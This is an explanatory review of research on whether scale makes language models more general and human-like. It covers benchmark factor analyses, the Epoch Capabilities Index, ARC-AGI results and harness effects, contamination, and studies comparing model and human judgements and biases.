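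He also removes the general factor and examines the correlations that remain, adding GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and using the 19 models with scores on all five tests. Most of these correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets them as trade-offs in which a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. However, much of this pattern follows from the method's arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, like deviations from an average. This makes the average correlation about −1/4 whether or not any trade-off exists. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still rise together, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that harder reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate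 abilities.

The evidence that a general factor exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is fading. Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times and compared the first component of the real scores with those of the shuffled scores. The real one was larger than chance would explain in all seven groups of models and tests he could check, including the periods with seven or eight models.

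### What can produce a general factor

A general factor describes differences within a population of models, but it does not show that any one model contains a single faculty of intelligence. If ten developers each sold a program made of a chess engine and a separate translator, and richer developers bought better versions of both, chess and translation scores would correlate strongly across the ten programs even though the two parts share nothing. Psychologists have argued for a century over the same question in people. Some attribute the correlations to a common cause, such as the efficiency of the brain, and others to many overlapping processes.

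A general factor also doesn't measure how broad a model is. If every model's score on one test rose by 30 points, all the correlations would stay the same. An ability that every model lacks cannot appear in the analysis, because the models' scores on it don't differ. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero on long-term memory storage, so an analysis of those two models would miss it. Applying the definitions of generality in the previous section therefore requires evidence about the level of each ability as well as the correlations.

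Release dates account for part of the factor, but a good part remains when their effect is removed. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so a table that mixes them will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model lay above or below the line. On the five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive.

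Removing the effect of dates does not remove the effect of size, since developers often release small and large models in the same month. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In his statistical model, size influences several separate capabilities, which produce the test scores with some error. The dominant factor then disappears, and his model does better than ordinary factor analysis on fit measures that reward simplicity. This mostly supports the claim that scale brings generality, because it means that larger models tend to be better across the tests. However, it weakens the idea that they improve because they have more of one underlying ability.

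Shared training data can have the same effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more from that text may do better on many exams at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models and work to improve those scores. A laboratory that trains for ten well-known tests can raise its scores on all ten without improving the model much at anything else. By contrast, people who take an intelligence test usually haven't spent months preparing for that exact test.

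The choice of tests also matters. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the abilities that test questions demand, attributes some of the disagreement between studies to narrow sets of tests. For example, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić had reported a single general factor in an earlier paper from 2023. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human ability, and AI may need a different set.

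Even if a general factor is real, correlations between familiar exams cannot show whether it reflects achievement, meaning knowledge and skill gained from training, or the ability to handle something new. Ilić and Gignac leave this open and call their factor "artificial general ability" for that reason. In a separate 2024 paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that the evidence may favour achievement, because a test of intelligence needs novel problems and it is hard to tell how novel a question is to a model trained on much of the internet.

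### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise a model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version built from 39 benchmarks and reports that the scores predicted from a model's ECI match its actual scores very well.

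The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The slope s differs between benchmarks. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, 73% when s(C − D) is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Equal gains in capability therefore produce smaller and smaller gains in score as a benchmark saturates. Models from different years can still share a scale because their benchmarks overlap. An easy benchmark links early models to middle ones, and a harder benchmark links the middle ones to the latest.

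The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A rise of 20 points therefore means a gain as large as the one between those two models, not 15% more intelligence.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Two years at the faster rate add 28 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The difference between the two rates fits the shift towards reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought at the end of 2024, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

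These results make the fading general factor harder to assess. Reasoning models could quickly raise the average across benchmarks while improving some abilities much more than others, and the ECI would show only the overall rise. Its trend could therefore be a straight line whether abilities are rising together or diverging.

A single score is good enough for comparing models released years apart, which is what Epoch AI designed it for. It is less reliable for choosing between current models. For example, the 90% intervals for OpenAI's o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) overlap. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and also warn that overall scores contain substantial measurement noise.

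A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank in one category typically accounts for less than half of the variation in its rank in another. The correlation may be weaker still among models of the same age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Beyond the main dimension in the scores, Epoch AI also found a smaller one, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

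Someone choosing a model for a particular job should therefore look at tests that resemble the job, and someone who wants to know whether models are becoming more general needs the separate scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for a change in the pace of progress using four measures rather than the index alone. They include a combined mathematics score and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

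The index works least well for comparing people with models. Some tasks are trivial for almost any person but hard for leading models, and others are the reverse, so a single difficulty rating for each task can't fit both groups.

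## Whether larger models cope with unfamiliar tasks

Most of the tests behind the general factor are familiar kinds of exam, and a model can do well on them after reading many similar questions. Generalising to new tasks means doing a task whose method the model has not already learned. A high score alone does not prove that a model can do this, because it could have reached the right answers in other ways.

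A model asked for 37 × 48 may recall the answer, 1,776, because that exact calculation appeared in its training data. It may interpolate, estimating the answer from similar examples such as 37 × 47 and 38 × 48. Or its training may have covered two-digit multiplication as a whole. There are only 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, so a large collection of text could contain nearly all of them, and almost none of these problems would be unfamiliar to the model.

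A new task might use an invented operation ◇, explained only by three examples: 3 ◇ 4 = 19, 2 ◇ 5 = 17 and 1 ◇ 1 = 3. To find 4 ◇ 6, the model has to work out a rule that fits (multiply the two numbers, then add both of them) and apply it, which gives 34. But if developers have trained the model on a million puzzles with invented operations, this kind of task is familiar and only the particular rule is new. How new a task is therefore depends on the training data, which the developers of leading models mostly keep secret.

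### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues published a list of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. For example, the small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply in the larger versions. If such jumps are common, nobody can predict what a larger model will do by extrapolating from smaller ones.

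Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
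| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a task has ten steps and every step must be right, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 80% will still fail about nine tasks in ten. A further rise to 95% lifts its success rate to about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a partly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how many symbols in each answer were wrong, performance improved much more smoothly with model size.

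Their explanation fits those examples well, and Wei and colleagues had already noticed that prediction error on some of the tasks fell gradually before the jump. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done correctly, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Neither side's curves show whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. A larger model may get each step right more often because it has learned a general method or because it has absorbed more examples.

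### Three versions of one test

ARC-AGI is Chollet's attempt to build a test that nobody can prepare for. Its tasks use no language and assume only what young children know, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test and has made it harder twice.

A task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. Each task has a different hidden rule, which turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A simple rule might be to reflect every shape across a line. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner exactly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

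ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, for example by applying several in sequence. A task takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. Between two and ten untrained people tried each task, and the foundation kept only the tasks that at least two people solved. Every task can therefore be solved by some people, but one person would not necessarily solve them all.

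ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small video games. Each is played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers checked that a program making a million random moves could not get past any level except the easy first one. They also looked for pairs of games that one short program could solve, and treated those pairs as too similar.

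Scores have risen faster with each version. The table gives an early result, a later one and the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* up to 20 November 2026. Some of the earlier figures come from competitions with small budgets and different private tasks, so the table shows the general trend more reliably than the exact gains.

| Version | Early score | Later score | Highest by November 2026 |
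|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 53.5% (2024 competition) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 competition) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

More than one company has achieved scores like those in the third column. On ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7%, also in November.

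These percentages mean something different in the third version. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is (human moves ÷ AI moves)², capped at 100%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. People completed every game, but in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

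Squaring makes progress look more abrupt, since a model that halves its moves can quadruple its score, but it probably isn't the main reason for the rapid rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in the games they solved.

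### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines how much of its past it can see.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system keeps that reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

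OpenAI had shown in July how much memory matters. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

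Astra's results at different reasoning settings support the same explanation. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% at the lowest setting ("none") and 98.6% at the highest. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so keeping the history helped far more than thinking longer before each move.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises this gap, but its headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter gave Astra a memory, but Astra still had to work out the rules and choose the moves. A harness can also contain a person's solution, which is a different kind of help. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly rules out harnesses built for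 the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models in the same harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. The 99.9% score better reflects what customers get, because OpenAI's products normally keep the model's reasoning, but it depends on a reasoning record that ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter result, so the November scores probably also come from set-ups with each provider's own memory features.

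With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median number of moves among people who finished the level, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or at least $170 a game, while the human testers received about $18 for each game they completed.

### Targeted training

Sceptics can accept all these scores and still doubt that the tasks were unfamiliar to the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had trained o3-preview, the first model to do very well on ARC-AGI-1, on 75% of that dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of plain numbers, referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

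A developer who has seen only the public tasks can still prepare a model for the private ones by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this process could produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most of what the private set might contain. In the paper's view, something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it.

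The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% to better reasoning, which helped it solve five games that no model had solved before. However, Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and only tied with two other models. It even did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way, though a single game is weak evidence.

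If success on ARC-AGI-2 came from a broad ability to handle new problems, it should carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3, but for some models it hardly does. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. The squared formula and the loss of reasoning between moves may account for part of such a gap, as OpenAI's July experiment suggests, but these results make it unsafe to infer general adaptability from one format.

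The best reply to the sceptics is that targeted training does not reveal the rules of a private game. Astra still had to work them out, and it usually did so in fewer moves than people needed. Practice on similar games may have made this easier, much as experience with video games helps a person. The results are therefore good evidence that leading models can learn new rules within a familiar kind of task, but weaker evidence that they can do so in an entirely new kind. ARC Prize also points out that the games are tightly limited and predictable, unlike most situations outside a test.

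### Contaminated and faulty tests

Contamination means that test questions or their answers got into the training data. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a benchmark with both faults can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may pass a faulty check because it has memorized the expected solution.

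These faults undermine many reported gains, but they apply less to ARC-AGI. Its official scores come from unpublished tasks, and people have solved every game. The tasks could still leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's computers. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the "semi-private" tasks in ARC-AGI-2, and keep a fully private set for competitions.

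Another objection is that the puzzles may not matter much in practice. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models' scores on the first two versions did not closely match which models people preferred or how well the models did on practical tasks. They propose measuring generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks. That measure is sensible for choosing a product, but it cannot replace a test of unfamiliar tasks, because a model that had practised every task in the range would get a perfect score without meeting anything new.

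### Learning that lasts

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Astra can learn the rules of a game and use them on later levels, but it keeps what it has learned only in its notes and history, and has to start again once those are gone. A person who has played the same game keeps some of the skill without any notes. Hendrycks and colleagues found this gap in long-term memory storage. ARC-AGI-3 does not test it, because a player never has to carry anything from one game to another.

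Developers can reply that a model with stored notes does not need to change its parameters. The adapter results show how much good notes can help within one game. Notes could also last for months, but the model would have to find and apply the right ones each time, and it is unclear how well that works for a skill that takes long practice.

Another reply is that networks can change their parameters while in use. In test-time training, a system adjusts its parameters on the examples in a new task before answering. Systems using this method won the ARC Prize competitions in 2024 and 2025, but they learned from a few examples to solve one puzzle at a time. Learning this way over years of varied work would require a system to keep adding skills without damaging old ones. The objection therefore still counts against the claim that models learn as people do, though not against their ability to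 handle an unfamiliar task in one session.

### What model size contributed

Making models larger was not enough to solve ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, after years of growth in model size and training data, models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Progress came when models began to use computation to work through each task.

The early results were expensive. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that o3-preview scored 75% at $200 a task and 88% at more than $1,000. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its work raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task.

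The ten-step example shows why checking helps. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes 10.7% of the tasks. If it notices every failed step and retries it once, its success rate per step becomes 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and it completes 66% of the tasks. Real models miss some of their errors, so they gain less.

Better training then reduced the need for such long reasoning. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% for about $0.49 a task, roughly 1/400 of o3-preview's cost. Reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot, though its effect is again hard to separate from that of other changes. It can also make the test's format more familiar to the model, so even measuring its effect separately would not show how much of the gain extends to other unfamiliar tasks.

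Very small networks provide the clearest evidence that size isn't essential for these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. However, these systems can only do grid puzzles, so their scores are evidence about a method of solving the test, not about general ability.

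Size still seems to help general-purpose models. In Anthropic's 5.5 generation, the small model Haiku scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, the medium-sized Sonnet 83.9% and the large Opus 93.3%. The difference was much greater on ARC-AGI-3, where Haiku scored 2.8% and Sonnet 72.4%. Anthropic does not publish the models' parameter counts, and they may differ in training or in how they were tested. Yet Haiku 5.5 far outscored the older large model Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5 had led the commercial models in ARC Prize's December 2025 results with 37.6%. In less than a year, improvements other than size had more than made up for the difference in size between the two models on this test.

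## Whether larger models judge and err like people

A model that plays ARC-AGI's games as efficiently as people may still play them very differently. "Human-like" has at least four senses. A model can get the same scores as people. It can make the same judgements and mistakes, question by question. It can encode words and images in internal patterns that resemble those in a human brain. And it can learn as people do, from similar amounts and kinds of experience. One kind of likeness doesn't guarantee another. Two pupils who both score 70% in an exam, for example, may have got different questions wrong.

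Researchers can give people and models the same questions and compare the answers one by one to look for shared judgements and mistakes. The results depend heavily on whether the questions have correct answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

For questions with a correct answer, a common measure is error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. A model and a person agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two accurate test-takers will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure corrects for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

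κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two always succeed and fail on the same questions, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a person is 80% accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, so they agree 77% of the time by chance. They can agree at most 85% of the time, because in 100 questions the person makes 20 mistakes and the model makes 5, which leaves at least 15 questions that only the person gets wrong. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.85 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or about 0.35.

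| Model's accuracy (person: 80%) | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 81% | 0.08 |

A model that is far more accurate than people can't make all the same mistakes, however it works inside. This limit only applies to questions with right and wrong answers, so a very capable model could still agree with people about how much blame a careless driver deserves. Error consistency is also a coarse measure, since it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a toaster, the measure counts them as agreeing.

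### Image classifiers

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that the image classifiers they tested made mistakes much like one another's, but that these overlapped with people's mistakes little more than would be expected by chance. In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues tested newer networks on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches and pictures with added noise. The best networks matched people's accuracy on most of the sets but still made different mistakes. In many cases, networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many images made more human-like mistakes.

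Thomas Fel and colleagues reported the opposite trend in 2022. They compared which parts of a picture people and 84 networks rely on to recognise an object, and how they use those parts. The more accurate networks resembled people less. In 2025 Drew Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern across three benchmarks. Networks' resemblance to human and other primate vision had once risen with their accuracy, but it levelled off or fell as they reached or passed human accuracy.

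The limit on κ can't explain Fel's result, because a network could classify every picture correctly while relying on the same parts of it as people do. Fel and colleagues also devised a training method that made networks both more accurate and more human-like. Accuracy therefore doesn't require the trade-off they found, which seems to come from how developers usually train networks.

A model's size may matter less than its training for how closely its judgements match people's. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues in which a vision model's size had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's responses, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. E, Du and colleagues trained three models of about 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters to pick the odd one out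 of three objects as people do, and to give the probable reason for people's choice. After this training, all three matched between 56% and 57% of people's choices, where guessing would match a third, so the largest model had almost no advantage.

### Reasoning errors that appeared and then vanished

Language models went through a stage of making human-like mistakes. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 trick problems. These were new versions of classic problems, written so that the models couldn't simply recall the answers. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. Many people say day 30, but the answer is day 59.

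| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger ones understood the problems well enough to fall for the trick, and the davinci models fell for it more often than people did. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. The same thing happened with questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the mistake 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), found the same kind of errors in two models from other developers, BLOOM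 and LLaMA, which gave the tempting answer 56% and 63% of the time, respectively.

The early rise fits the idea that scale makes models more human-like, but the later fall doesn't show what more scale alone would do, because OpenAI had also changed its training methods and published few details. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the written working that most ChatGPT answers included, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the problems right when the researchers told it to answer as briefly as possible.

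Later studies mostly agree that human-like errors have become less common on familiar tests. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. One is framing, in which wording changes a choice. For example, a patient might prefer a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate, even though the second surgeon has the better record. Larger models tended to be less biased, though the difference varied by bias. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer to 74% of the framing questions, compared with 18% for the larger and newer phi-4. Both almost always avoided confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make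 the errors earlier studies found on classic tests.

Some human biases persist in large models. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini misjudged how common certain words are in ways that suggest the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging things more common if examples come to mind easily. But on a logic puzzle that exposes confirmation bias, the same models beat people in every condition except when ChatGPT answered in Russian.

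A model can stop making human errors without becoming more rational. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers differed from those people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers. The study rated GPT-4 the most human-like model overall, at 73.3%, but it also counted correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like, so a model can rise in such a ranking just by getting more answers right.

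In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that models often erred in the opposite direction from people. He gave seven models 30 business decisions, each in a plain version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, affected the models as it does people. Framing reliably pushed their answers in the opposite direction from people's, and the effects of three other biases leaned that way in all seven models.

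More reasoning didn't help either, although the experiment was a weak test of this. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but at that setting Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used only 118. The experiment also had just five questions for each bias.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces the biases to several sources. Models pick up human errors from their training text, and people who rate their answers may reward biases they share. A model's architecture can add other biases, such as sensitivity to the order of options. Because the sources differ, more scale could weaken some biases and leave others unchanged.

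### CogGym

In most of these tests, a better model is bound to make fewer of the errors people make. CogGym, a collection of 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers, mostly avoids this problem because many of its questions, such as who deserves blame for an accident or what a speaker meant, have no correct answer. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The models got the same instructions, materials and response options as the original participants, and answered each question ten times.

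The measure of fit is R², the squared correlation between people's and the model's average answers within an experiment. It runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compare the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's runs that did. They then average R² over the experiments.

R² is the squared correlation between people's answers and a model's, so a high value shows that the two follow the same pattern, possibly reversed, but not that the answers are close in size. If people rate the blame in three cases at 20, 50 and 80, a model that answers 40, 50 and 60 gets a perfect 1, although its ratings are much closer together. A model that answered 80, 50 and 20 would also get 1, because squaring removes the correlation's minus sign.

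To see how well people agree with one another, Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into halves and correlated the halves' average answers, then adjusted the correlation because each half was smaller than the full group. They could do this only for experiments with enough data on individual participants, so the table also gives the best model's fit on those experiments.

| | Text | Images | Video |
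|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough individual data | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best fit in each column of the second row. Its fit is still far from human reliability, and on video the gap is wider than the headline figure of 0.43 suggests. Gemini also had few competitors on video, since no Claude or GPT model has a video score.

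Wu and colleagues checked whether poor data or faulty copies of the experiments could explain the gap. They repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini's R² on the same experiments was 0.62. Most of the gap therefore seems real, though 0.84 may be a fairer target than 0.95 for a model compared with one particular group of people. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini's answers were closer to the original participants' answers than the new participants' were.

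Models also give less varied answers than people. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the spread of people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 38% and Claude Opus's had 10%. Models did better when researchers asked them to predict how a group of people would respond, so they can predict human disagreement better than their own answers suggest.

### Model size and fit in CogGym

CogGym provides the best evidence that larger models judge more like people. Among models with public parameter counts, the correlation between size and fit to human judgments was 0.81 for text, about 0.75 for images and 0.81 for video. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the text score rose from 0.10 at 1 billion parameters to 0.25 at 3 billion, 0.35 at 8 billion and 0.48 at 70 billion.

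Larger models also tend to be newer, so Wu and colleagues fitted a regression with both variables:

fit = β_size × log₁₀(parameters) + β_time × release date + error

The first coefficient gives the change in fit for a model ten times larger but released at the same time, and the second gives the change for a newer model of the same size. Size had a clear positive effect for text, images and video. Release date had no clear effect for text or images and a small positive one for video, about 0.026 a year. Among these models, size seems to matter more than whatever else developers improved over the two years. But larger models are usually trained on more data too, and the regression can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

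The pattern is less clear among the newest and largest models. Llama 4 Maverick, though newer and much larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored only 0.40 on text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 on text, no better than the 0.52 of GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On images, GPT-5.2 did improve on GPT-4o, scoring 0.47 to its 0.30. The regression leaves out both OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes. The gains in text may come largely from small models becoming able to understand the questions at all, with much slower progress after that.

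Fit also rose far more slowly than scores in mathematics, coding and science over the same period. Comparing the slopes directly is risky because R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales, but the leading models came close to the maximum exam scores while still leaving much of the variation in people's judgements unexplained. A computer can automatically check answers in mathematics and coding, but not judgements such as how much blame a driver deserves. Wu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding improved faster because automatic checking gives developers abundant material for reinforcement learning.

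Physical reasoning was the weakest topic, with an average R² for Gemini 3.1 Pro of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. In one experiment, people and models had to say which of two objects was under a cloth. When it was a bicycle, 97% of the 29 people recognised it, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, apparently because they mistook the outline of the cloth for the outline of the object. Wu and colleagues picked this case because the models did so badly on it, so it isn't typical.

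### Whether the models are too good to match people

Wu and colleagues reject the explanation that fit is low because the models reason better than people, as they did on the trick problems. Only 11 of their 258 experiments had accuracy figures, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also tended to match people's answers better in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them, with a correlation of 0.72.

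This makes it unlikely that superior ability explains the low fit in those 11 experiments, but it is weak evidence about what happens once a model is far better than people. The sample is tiny, and the plausible range for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. Wu and colleagues also looked for tasks that people do nearly perfectly, which leaves a model little room to surpass them. On such tasks, a more accurate model almost has to look more human-like. In the ChatGPT study, most people got the trick problems wrong, so a more accurate model had to look less human-like.

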